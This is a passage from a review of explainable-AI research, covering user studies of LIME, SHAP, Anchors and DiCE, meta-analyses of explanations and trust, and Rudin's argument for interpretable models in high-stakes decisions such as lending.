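In the doctoral thesis *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Meza Martínez (2023) tried to reduce this problem by making the packages more alike. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE, and covered a neural network's decisions to approve or reject bank loans. In workshops, three data scientists and three researchers in human-computer interaction gave the explanations similar colours and layouts. LIME and SHAP stayed as bars, while the rules from Anchors and the counterfactuals from DiCE became tables. The team considered drawing these as bars too, but worried that readers would think each condition had its own effect. Delaunay took that risk to test every method in both forms.

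Nine graduates then commented on the first version of the designs, and two larger groups tested later versions online. Many people in the first online group wanted the LIME and SHAP charts to show more than five features. Some also found the SHAP chart hard to follow because features that helped the applicant changed sides between approvals and rejections. The next version kept these features on one side, showed seven features, and gave three counterfactuals instead of one.

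Each online participant studied eight loan decisions with one type of explanation, then predicted the network's decisions on eight new applications without any explanation. The table gives average ratings of understanding, out of seven, and the number of correct predictions.

| Explanation | Understanding, 235 people | Correct, 235 people | Understanding, 252 people | Correct, 252 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
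| Anchors | 4.92 | 4.31 | 4.08 | 5.73 |
| DiCE | 5.20 | 3.95 | 3.94 | 5.39 |
| LIME | 4.99 | 3.88 | 4.19 | 5.90 |
| SHAP | 5.17 | 3.52 | 3.89 | 5.54 |

Ratings of understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the four methods in either test. This fits the idea that much of the difference between methods in other surveys comes from how the explanations were presented. However, the online participants never saw the original designs, so it is unclear whether the redesign removed a difference or there was none before. Each person also saw only one method, whereas Aechtner's students could compare LIME with SHAP directly.

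In the first online test, people predicted the network's decisions no better than by guessing, which would average 4 out of 8. People who saw anchors did significantly better than those who saw SHAP (p = 0.010), which Meza Martínez attributes to the clear coverage of the rules. But the published averages imply that people who saw anchors were not reliably better than chance, while those who saw SHAP were reliably worse (p ≈ 0.01). A confusing SHAP chart may therefore explain the difference at least as much as helpful rules do.

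In the second online test, people made more correct predictions than in the first but felt they understood less. Average scores rose from 3.92 to 5.64, while perceived understanding fell from 5.07 to 4.03 and trust from 5.09 to 3.71. Meza Martínez had chosen similar applications for the second test, so lessons from one were more likely to apply to the next. The network was also more likely to reject these applications, which Meza Martínez thinks may have lowered the ratings. The cause is uncertain because the people, applications and designs all changed between the tests. But anyone who used the ratings to judge whether predictions had improved would have reached the wrong conclusion.

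### What people looked at and what they preferred

Nineteen people then came to a laboratory and saw all four explanations for one approved and one rejected loan. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 90 times a second. They also rated and ranked the explanations and discussed them in interviews.

*Does this Explanation Help?* (Meza Martinez, Nadj and colleagues, 2023) reports that users did not necessarily prefer simple explanations and found some explanations useful only in certain situations. The preference for more detail is believable because the online participants had also asked for more features, and people in the credit study by Liedeker and colleagues preferred two or three features to one. The paper also reports that gender and previous experience with AI strongly influenced preferences. That claim needs more evidence because, with 19 participants, the smaller gender group had at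 most nine people.

Eye tracking can reveal things people don't mention in an interview, such as never having looked at part of a chart. But a long look at a bar may mean either that someone finds it useful or that they can't work out what it means. Interviews can help distinguish the two, though people don't always know why they prefer something.

*When recommendations are explainable* (2026) reports a larger experiment that included eye tracking. It compared explanations of a recommender's individual suggestions, of the whole system and of both, presented as text alone or with illustrations. Such a design can test whether the kind of explanation changes what people look at. It is harder to show that looking at something changes their trust, because people choose where to look.

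### Watching data scientists use the tools

Many of SHAP's users are data scientists checking their own models. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then planted those problems in a dataset and watched 11 other data scientists look for them while examining a model that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year.

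Six participants used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The model is interpretable because each contribution can be plotted as an exact curve. The other five used SHAP charts of a more complex model based on many decision trees. Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

| Problem | Found by, out of 11 |
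|---|---|
| Using a model of 1994 data to predict incomes today | 10 |
| Trying to improve the model by studying only 20 errors | 8 |
| Missing ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Education included as two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

The false ages produced an obvious spike at 38 in the charts. One participant noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test, whose result matched SHAP's because it used the same faulty data, and concluded that nothing was wrong. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

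The researchers had to watch and listen to people to learn that they had seen the spike and explained it away. A test score would have been the same for someone who had missed the spike. The two mistakes need different remedies, since a larger label on the chart might help a person who overlooked the spike, but not one who saw it and thought it made sense.

Some participants also said they trusted the tools because the tools were popular and publicly available. Kaur and colleagues didn't compare a well-known tool with an unknown one, so they can't show how much reputation affected that trust.

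### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had worked with machine learning. Half of them, chosen at random, saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to put the model to use. Across all groups, about two thirds thought the model was ready for use.

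Only 5.6% of people accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for the other two types of chart. About half did not understand the axes at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

Users of the interpretable additive model answered more questions correctly than users of SHAP, felt more confident that they understood the charts and found the task less demanding. Clearer charts alone could have produced this advantage, because the charts had different designs and the questions mostly tested whether people could read them, for example by asking for the third most important feature. Kaur and colleagues wanted to keep the model the same by explaining the additive model with SHAP too, but the computation was impractical.

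### Robots that explain themselves in words or numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 computer-science students taking an AI course with 83 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had no training in AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and level of education. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet while robots crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch their food.

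Three robots made identical moves but commented on them differently. One gave reasons in words, generated by the same kind of program that produced the Frogger rationales. Another only announced each move, such as "I will move right." The third displayed its numerical estimates of how good each possible move was, without labels. People ranked the robots on five qualities and explained their choices.

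Overall, both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons. The groups differed more when choosing between announcements and numbers:

| Quality | AI students | People without AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | No clear preference | Announcements |
| Friendliness | Announcements | Announcements |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear preference |
| Willingness to give it another chance | No clear preference | Announcements |
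| Understandability | Announcements | Announcements |

The AI students thought the robot with numbers was more intelligent than the one with announcements, even though they found it harder to understand. Judging by their comments, this was partly because many took the numbers as a sign of logical thinking or thought they could use them to fix the robot if it failed. Only a few worked out what the numbers meant. Even with labels, the numbers would have shown which move the robot favoured but not why.

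Some people without AI training also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. The evidence is better for the students, because their rankings also favoured the numbers for intelligence. For the other group, it comes mainly from written comments, and the researchers don't report how many people made such comments, so we can't tell how common this reasoning is.

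The robots' moves were the same, so the comments must have caused the differences in people's opinions of the robots. But the comments varied in both form and content. The numbers also had no labels, so these results may not apply to a well-explained table of figures. And because people had to rank the robots without ties, a strong preference looks the same as a slight one.

The numbers were the most direct evidence of how the robots chose their moves. People ranked them lowest overall and the generated reasons highest, so they favoured readability over faithfulness.

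### Experts and novices

In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, experience with machine learning helped people read the charts. More experienced participants also had less confidence in the explanations and the model, and were less willing to put the model to use. Experience correlated weakly with confidence, at −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model. Some experienced people still relied on their intuition and missed obvious warning signs.

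Training can therefore make people better at reading an explanation but also lead them to expect too much of it. The AI students had learned to solve problems with numbers, so they assumed that the robot's numbers would be useful too. People who told Collaris and colleagues that they knew more about AI scored slightly lower, while experienced data scientists scored better. These results are compatible because saying you know about AI is different from having worked with it for years.

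AI training may not be the only cause of the difference between the two groups who ranked the robots. The students came from one university and the other group from a website for paid work. Students who choose an AI course may have liked numbers before they enrolled. Testing the same students before and after the course would give better evidence of what the training changed.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found no significant effect of participants' backgrounds. But only about seven of its 26 participants had little or no experience with AI tools, so the study could have missed even a large difference.

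Expertise in the subject of a decision is different from expertise in AI. Meza Martínez describes an experiment by Jesus and colleagues in which professional fraud analysts made their most precise decisions, but also their slowest, when they had no explanation. Herm and colleagues chose medical students over experienced doctors because they thought the doctors might already have strong opinions about medical AI. The students' ratings may be a poor guide to what practising doctors would prefer.

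In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), experts commented on the quality of the dataset, while people without a technical background suggested ways to make the explanations easier to use. Developers who test explanations only on their colleagues may therefore hear very little about what would confuse their customers.

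## Reviews and meta-analyses of user studies

Most user studies of explanations are too small to detect modest effects, and many contradict one another. Reviewers look for patterns across them by counting how many studies found an effect or by using meta-analysis, which averages the measured effects and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

### What researchers have tested

Rong and colleagues drew their 97 papers from five years of leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. They list about 14 papers that used interpretable models and about 56 that used black boxes, with three papers in both groups. About 35 papers used feature attribution, about eight used concepts, seven used examples and four used counterfactuals. The literature is therefore mostly about post-hoc explanations, especially attributions.

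The survey also sorts papers by whether explanations did better than no explanation. Some papers appear in both columns because their results were mixed.

| Outcome | Papers finding a benefit | Papers finding no benefit, harm or mixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 9 |
| Perceived understanding | 8 | 3 |
| Tested understanding | 8 | 7 |
| Quality of decisions made with AI | 9 | 3 |

Explanations raised perceived understanding more consistently than tested understanding. Four of the 11 papers on tested understanding reported mixed results. In one of them, Hase and Bansal found that LIME helped people understand models of tabular data but not models of text.

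Such counts are a crude guide because they give a study with 12 school students per group the same weight as one with 1,250 people in five groups. They also don't distinguish a small study that missed a real benefit from a large one that found none.

The survey also contrasts two papers on whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. Cheng and colleagues found that they did, although perceived understanding didn't improve. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference. (Rong and colleagues mistakenly write that the interpretable models in that experiment came with SHAP values.)

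### How much explanations improve decisions

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled experiments from nine articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27. Both included only classification tasks in which different people received different kinds of help. The table gives differences in accuracy, measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

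| Meta-analysis | AI advice with explanations, compared with no help | AI advice with explanations, compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 [0.39, 0.79] | 0.07 [−0.15, 0.30] |
| Haag | 0.52 [0.28, 0.76] | 0.09 [0.01, 0.16] |

The larger figures support the claim that explainable AI improves people's performance, but they include the benefit of the AI's advice as well as that of the explanation. The last column shows the effect of the explanation alone, which is very small. In many of the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, the standard deviation was around 10 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 is about one extra right decision in every 110.

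The effect also varies between settings. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could be from −0.59 to 0.74. Haag's published figures imply a range of roughly −0.3 to 0.5, or from three more mistakes in every 100 decisions to five fewer. Five of the 68 comparisons account for much of this variation. Removing them barely changes the average but makes the results much more consistent.

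Even the same method can have different effects on different tasks. In two experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues, people who saw anchor explanations were 3.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting reoffending than people who got only the AI's advice, but 3 points more accurate at predicting income. Each group had only 50 people, so chance may explain part of the difference between the tasks.

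A designer who adds an explanation should therefore expect little change in accuracy on average, and can't tell from the average whether their users will do better or worse. The average also doesn't support any particular format, because it combines many. The designer would learn more from a trial with the intended users and task. About 65 people per group would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.5, at the top of Haag's range, but detecting an effect of 0.09 would take about 1,900.

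### Pooled results by form and method

Haag also compared three types of explanation. Compared with advice alone, feature attributions changed accuracy by 0.11 standard deviations [0.02, 0.19], examples by 0.07 [−0.14, 0.27] and counterfactuals by −0.02 [−0.26, 0.21]. The differences between the types are not significant (p = 0.49), but the intervals are wide enough that attributions could have an advantage of nearly 0.4 over counterfactuals, several times the average benefit of having an explanation. Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance is therefore too strong.

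These categories don't separate form from method either. "Feature attribution" covers both heat maps and lists of important features, and Haag groups anchors with counterfactuals. Most of the studies used post-hoc methods, so Haag could not compare these methods with interpretable models and leaves that to future research. Haag also excluded experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, so the pooled figures measure the quality of people's decisions, not how well they understood the model when tested.

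Schemmer and colleagues compared types of data. They found that people given AI advice with explanations were more accurate than people with no AI help by 0.72 standard deviations on text, but by only 0.01 on tables. Because the comparison group had no AI help, the difference between text and tables may have more to do with the advice than with the explanations. Fourteen of the 23 comparisons on text also came from a single article.

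Explanations can also add little to what people already know about a task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments on text. All three types of explanation helped people spot deceptive writing, but they gave people little new information for judging whether reviews were positive or negative. Most readers can tell whether a beer review is favourable without help, but they may not know which words are common in fake reviews.

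The largest recent meta-analysis seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). But this difference comes from comparing separate experiments, so the systems that gave explanations may also have been better or had easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also excluded simple predictive models, so their results can't show whether interpretable models help.

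### Explanations and trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Atf and Lewis call this moderate in one place and weak in another. A correlation of 0.2 means that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also differed widely between studies, and chance explains only about a fifth of that variation. Atf and Lewis count the forms and methods the studies used but don't estimate separate effects for them, so their analysis can't show whether people trust charts more than text, or interpretable models more than post-hoc explanations.

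*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about explainability, understanding and trust. Users who gave higher ratings for explainability also tended to give higher ratings for understanding, and those who did so tended to report more trust. The researchers say that their design does not allow causal conclusions, so the results don't show that explanations cause trust.

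Experimental results are less consistent. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of 20 papers on explainability with an average of 285 participants, reports that explanations increased trust in several studies but not in others. Heat maps helped in some complex visual tasks, while showing several explanations at once made people work harder. Röber and colleagues cite two experiments that found counterfactuals had an effect on trust and two that could not confirm one.

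### One word for several measures

Some of these conflicts arise because researchers use "trust" to mean different things. In the survey by Rong and colleagues, about ten papers used an established questionnaire and nine used their own questions, five of them with only a single statement. Other papers counted how often people agreed with the AI. One study of medical suggestions found that explanations increased agreement but not reported trust. Rong and colleagues list this study as a positive result in their text and as a mixed one in their table.

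People's reports of how much they rely on an AI system are also a poor guide to their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the system more also used its explanations more often, but the correlation was only 0.26. People who checked the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. One said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

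Users' ratings also depend on when a study asks for them. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people's ratings of their own understanding consistently fell once they had to apply it. Two studies of the same chart could therefore reach different conclusions if one asked for ratings before people applied their understanding and the other afterwards.

Combining different measures of trust under one name tends to hide the effects of form and method. If a text explanation makes people follow the AI more often but doesn't change how much they say they trust it, an average of the two measures will understate its effect on how often they follow the AI. Trust can also rightly fall, as it did when people saw SHAP explanations of the sexist model in John-Mathews's study. A reviewer who averages that result with an increase in trust in a good model may find no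 effect, even though trust moved in the right direction both times.

### What exaggerates differences

Studies with a higher risk of bias report larger benefits from adding explanations to AI advice. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or excluded participants. The average benefit was 0.05 standard deviations in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06).

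Small studies exaggerate differences more if researchers mainly publish significant results. With 20 people in each of two groups, an observed difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference between a chart and a sentence is 0.2 standard deviations, any significant result will be at least three times too large. Vaccaro and colleagues found that smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI, which can be a sign of selective publication, though another check suggested that no studies were missing. Haag found no such pattern.

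Measuring many outcomes increases the risk of false positives. A researcher who tests ten unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if form and method have no effect on any of them. Preregistration makes such results easier to spot.

Many studies also have no suitable control group. Haag found 235 articles that measured how well people performed tasks with explanations, but excluded 82 for this reason. As Rong and colleagues point out, a study that compares explanations only with each other will always rank one of them best, even if none of them helps. Readers may then credit that form or method with a benefit that doesn't exist.

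### What hides differences

Studies with small groups can also miss real effects, so a literature full of them can contain both exaggerated positive results and false null results. Imprecise measures, such as a single trust question, make real differences harder to detect too, because the answers vary randomly.

Many participants are crowdworkers, who are paid to take part online and have nothing at stake in the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that adding heat maps to an AI's advice cut manufacturing experts' median error rate to a fifth of what it was with the advice alone. That effect is far larger than the pooled average and may be unusual, but experts who know what a defect looks like can check a highlighted area in a way that crowdworkers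 can't.

Low stakes probably bias user-study results about form and method differently. People who skim an explanation will notice whether it is a chart or a paragraph, but they may not notice which procedure produced the numbers. Their ratings could therefore make form seem more important than it is, while their test scores would not show the benefits of a better method.

A single-session study can exaggerate the effect of form, because an unfamiliar chart may do badly at first and catch up later, as SHAP's force plot did among people who saw it second. It can also understate the effect, because people may need practice before they can benefit from a more informative explanation. Participants rarely get a chance to learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, found only ten studies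 that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task.

The task used in a study can affect whether it finds an effect. Rong and colleagues cite a study by Arora and colleagues that found differences between explanations when people had to change a model's output, but not when they only had to predict it. In a study of self-driving cars, Colley and colleagues found that explanations increased trust when they used a simulation, but not when they used real footage.

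Averages can also hide differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, explanations didn't significantly change clinicians' average trust or reliance. But among clinicians who found the explanations helpful, both low and high confidence ratings became more common, while the other clinicians' ratings hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the first group used the explanations to decide when to be confident. If so, the explanations worked for some clinicians, but a meta-analysis of average ratings would show almost no effect.

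## What the evidence implies for choosing between the two approaches

The pooled experiments are little help in choosing between an interpretable model and a black box with post-hoc explanations, because most of them tested only post-hoc methods. They also do little to weaken Rudin's case for interpretable models, since some of its main premises are about the models themselves, and user studies cannot test those premises.

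### Rudin's premises

The argument that Rudin makes for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions has five main premises:

| Premise | About users? |
|---|---|
| Where each input already means something, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes | No |
| A post-hoc explanation only approximates the black box, so it will sometimes be wrong | No |
| Even a correct explanation can leave out too much for people to see what the model is doing | Partly |
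| People often need to combine a score with facts the model lacks, which is hard if they don't know what it already counts | Yes |
| Complicated systems give people more chances to make mistakes | Yes |

Rudin's best evidence on accuracy comes from a 2018 contest run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models were just as accurate as black boxes on the contest's data, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with an interpretable model.

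Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. When data is limited, many different models usually fit it about equally well (Rudin calls these a Rashomon set), and at least one of them may be simple enough to read. Accurate interpretable models are therefore likely in many fields, but not guaranteed for any particular task. Many researchers still think that complex models often predict better. An organisation can settle the question for its own data by building both kinds and comparing them.

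Rudin suggests two rules that would push organisations towards interpretable models. Regulators could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or they could require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A company could satisfy the second, weaker rule by making a half-hearted attempt at an interpretable model, though outsiders with access to the data could embarrass it by building a better one.

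Rudin shows how much an explanation can leave out with two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence that the photograph shows a Siberian husky, and the other marks the evidence that it shows a flute, but the two maps look almost the same. A reader can tell from them which part of the photograph the network uses, but not how it uses that part.

The examples about users are less convincing as arguments for interpretable models. COMPAS scores ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. They could learn it from a list of the inputs, even if the model stayed unreadable, but they still wouldn't know how far to adjust the score. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or so facts that COMPAS needs, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, but a points system with 130 inputs would have the same problem. Rudin says COMPAS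 would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it, so these examples are partly about secrecy and the number of inputs.

User studies can test Rudin's claims about missing detail, outside facts and human error. So far the results are mixed. A readable model helped the loan applicants in John-Mathews's study but gave participants in Bell and colleagues' study no overall advantage, and showing people a formula's coefficients made it harder for them to catch its mistakes. These results weaken Rudin's claims about users but not those about accuracy and approximation.

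### Replies to Rudin

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate explanation can still produce knowledge if researchers acknowledge its limits and test what it suggests. Oh calls acknowledging those limits "bounded factivity". Oh uses "mediated understanding" to describe how knowledge emerges when researchers combine a model's behaviour, an explanation method, their own expertise and new measurements.

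Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Post-hoc explanations showed that the best network relied more on nerve tissue and two other types of cell than on the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually focus on. They also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue directly and found that fat cells lay significantly closer to the hormone-producing clusters in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

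The measurements support that finding whether or not the explanations were faithful. An unfaithful explanation would have wasted some of the researchers' effort. A refused loan applicant is in a much worse position, since they usually have only the explanation and no way to check it.

Oh also points out that interpretable models simplify the world just as post-hoc explanations simplify a model, so imperfect accuracy shouldn't disqualify either. This is a fair point about science, but it doesn't help a lender much, because an applicant wants to know why the model refused them. A points table shows exactly why, even if the points predict repayment poorly. A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, which adds a second possible error to the model's own.

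Oh limits the argument to models used for scientific discovery, relies on a single case study and leaves ethical duties aside. Rudin is mainly concerned with decisions about individual people, and accepts that black boxes can help people discover patterns in data. The two therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

Some researchers try to combine the approaches. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) favour neural networks with human knowledge built in. Designers build written rules into the network, then train it on data as usual. Garouani and colleagues argue that people need fewer explanations of such a network because they already know it will follow the rules. This argument holds only for behaviour the rules cover, and most existing networks of this kind are demonstrations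 rather than finished tools.

Building even one rule into a model could make a short explanation more useful. If a lender's network can never count a higher income against an applicant, an applicant told that $2,600 a month would have been enough to get the loan can safely assume the same of $3,000. Rudin treats constraints like this as a mild form of interpretability, so designers can choose something between a model they can read completely and one they know nothing about.

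### Trusted explanations of an untrustworthy model

People normally see an explanation without seeing the model, so their ratings can't establish that the explanation matches the model. For example, the two disease models work differently but have identical SHAP bars, which patients would presumably rate the same.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how badly this can mislead people with relevant training. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to help judges decide on bail. The students most wanted it to exclude race and gender and to include past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

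The model was a set of readable rules, but most of the 41 students in this stage never saw them. They saw one of three other sets of rules that a program had produced to imitate the model's verdicts. The researchers told each student that the rules they saw were an explanation of a black box, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Same verdict as the model | Would trust the model |
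|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups read rules in the same format, so the form of the explanation can't account for these differences. Only about ten people saw each version, so the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The gap between the versions with race and gender and those without is much too large to be due to chance.

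The explanations misled users even though they closely matched the model's predictions. As in Rudin's re-arrest example, correlated facts let the explanations reproduce nearly all the predictions using different inputs from the model's. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match every prediction and still misstate which inputs the model uses. In their proof, a forbidden input and a permitted input always have the same value. The model uses the forbidden one and the explanation uses the permitted one, so they agree on every case.

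The researchers set out to mislead people, so their numbers don't measure how often ordinary explanations do so by accident. But a company that chose its explanations based on customers' trust could mislead people in a similar way without meaning to.

This experiment gives Rudin some support, because nearly everyone who read the real model rejected it. But reading a model also has limits. The most trusted rules in the experiment are also an interpretable model. If a court adopted them, it would reach the same verdict as the rejected model for about 98% of defendants, and most law students would apparently approve. However readable a model's rules are, somebody has to compare its results across groups to find out whether it disadvantages one of them.

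Letting people question a model may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students a tool that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. That is encouraging, but with six people, the true share who would trust the model could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

### When post-hoc methods disagree

Users can also get conflicting explanations when nobody is trying to mislead them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used post-hoc methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists were concerned when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers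 differed, because the methods use different scales. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against the refusal.

Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME and SHAP. Their simplest measure compares the top k features from two explanations:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\text{number of features in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

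A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only features that have the same position in both lists. If one method's top three features are income, debt and age, in that order, and another's are debt, income and savings, feature agreement is two thirds but rank agreement is zero.

Agreement between explanation methods varied widely with the type of data. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words, so on average only about one word had the same position in both lists. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which regions of a photograph mattered, with a feature agreement of 0.95. But when the researchers compared two other methods pixel by pixel, the rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.001).

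Two methods can give a feature opposite signs and both be right. Suppose a lender's model adds 30 points for three past loans, 25 for four and 20 for five. For an applicant with four, SHAP will show that past loans helped if its baseline is an applicant with none. A method that measures the effect of a slight increase will show that they hurt, because one more would reduce the score by five points. Someone who knows what each method measures can learn from both.

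Practitioners don't usually settle disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people, from universities and companies, pairs of explanations for a network trained on the COMPAS data. When participants thought a pair disagreed, they chose SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and a method called Gradient × Input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, they cited a better fit with their intuition, and in 23%, that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

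Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The sample is small, but it offers no evidence that the profession has an accepted procedure.

Choosing by intuition is especially risky. The law students would have preferred explanations based on missed court dates to those based on race, which would have given them the wrong idea of how the model worked. A data scientist who discards an explanation because it looks strange may discard the one that reveals a fault.

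Post-hoc methods can disagree even about interpretable models, as Krishna and colleagues found with logistic regression. But users of such a model can inspect its coefficients to work out why the methods differ. For black boxes, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that post-hoc methods agree more often. Practitioners would then see fewer conflicts, though two methods can agree and both misdescribe the model.

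### A lender with tabular data

To choose between a points system and a more complex model, a lender with records of applicants' incomes, debts and repayments should first compare the models' accuracy. On the German credit data, Krishna and colleagues' random forest classified about 75% of applicants correctly, their logistic regression about 74%, their neural network about 70% and their boosted trees about 69%. They tested the models on 200 people, so the random forest classified two more applicants correctly than the logistic regression.

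The lender would need a much larger test to detect a small difference. If two models disagree about a tenth of applicants, measuring the gap in their accuracy to within one percentage point takes roughly 3,800 past cases. Accuracy alone is also not enough to choose a model. About 70% of the people in the German data were good risks, so approving everyone would have been about as accurate as using the neural network. Since a default usually costs more than a lost customer, the lender should also compare the cost of each model's mistakes.

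The next step is to decide what refused applicants must be able to do, because this determines what an explanation has to contain.

| What applicants should be able to do | What they need to see | Points system | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a mistake in their records | The facts the lender used | Easy to provide | Easy to provide |
| Find a change that would get them approved | Changes the lender has tested on the model | Calculated from the points | Found by a counterfactual search |
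| Predict the result of a very different application | The rule for every input | The complete table | Not available in readable form |
| Challenge an unfair rule | The rule and the results for each group | Both available | Only the results for each group |

If the lender wants applicants to do only the first two, a black box with well-tested counterfactuals may be enough. The lender can confirm each counterfactual by running the model on the changed application. If the lender also wants applicants to be able to predict other cases or challenge the rules, the points system has an advantage.

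Now suppose the two models are about equally accurate and the lender chooses the points system. It should fix the content of the explanation before comparing any designs. For an applicant with 52 points who needs 60, the content might be:

- The applicant's score and the score needed.
- Owing £2,000 less would add 10 points, which is enough.
- Another year in the same job would add 5 points, which is not enough alone.

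The lender can put these facts in a table, in sentences or on a number line. For sentences, a fixed template is safer than letting a language model write freely.

The lender could test the designs by randomly assigning each person to one and asking which changes would lead to approval. Some questions, such as whether moving house would help, should have "I can't tell" as the right answer. One application should contain an obviously wrong income, to see whether people notice. About 175 people per design would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two designs. People should rate the explanation only after they have tried to use it.

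The lender should choose mainly by the test scores. The designs may well tie, as they did in VanNostrand and colleagues' loan experiment, and then speed and ratings are good reasons to prefer one. Ratings can also show that people find an explanation insulting or confusing, which a test score might not.

If applicants find the complete points table overwhelming, the lender can keep the points system but show the short explanation first and offer the table to anyone who wants it. Low ratings for the table justify changing what applicants see, but not switching to a black box, which would leave the lender with no complete table to offer.

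Rudin acknowledges that building a good interpretable model can take more computation and expertise than training a black box. Some lenders also fear that applicants will game a published rule. Rudin replies that improving a credit score should mean becoming a better risk. That holds when applicants raise their score by paying off debts, but less so when the model gives points for asking for a particular loan amount.

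The decision is harder if the black box is clearly more accurate. The lender must weigh the harm to people whom the points system would wrongly refuse, or give loans they can't repay, against applicants' loss of a rule they can examine. User studies can help measure that loss by showing how much less people can do with counterfactuals than with the table, but they can't determine how much accuracy the lender should give up to avoid it.

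### Images and language models

The lender has a choice because applicants understand the inputs to its model. People don't understand pixels or the numbers inside a language model in the same way. Rudin's main example for images is a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored patches and is about as accurate as an ordinary network. But in the study by Kim and colleagues, people couldn't follow such a network's similarity judgments, so users may not find it much of a substitute.

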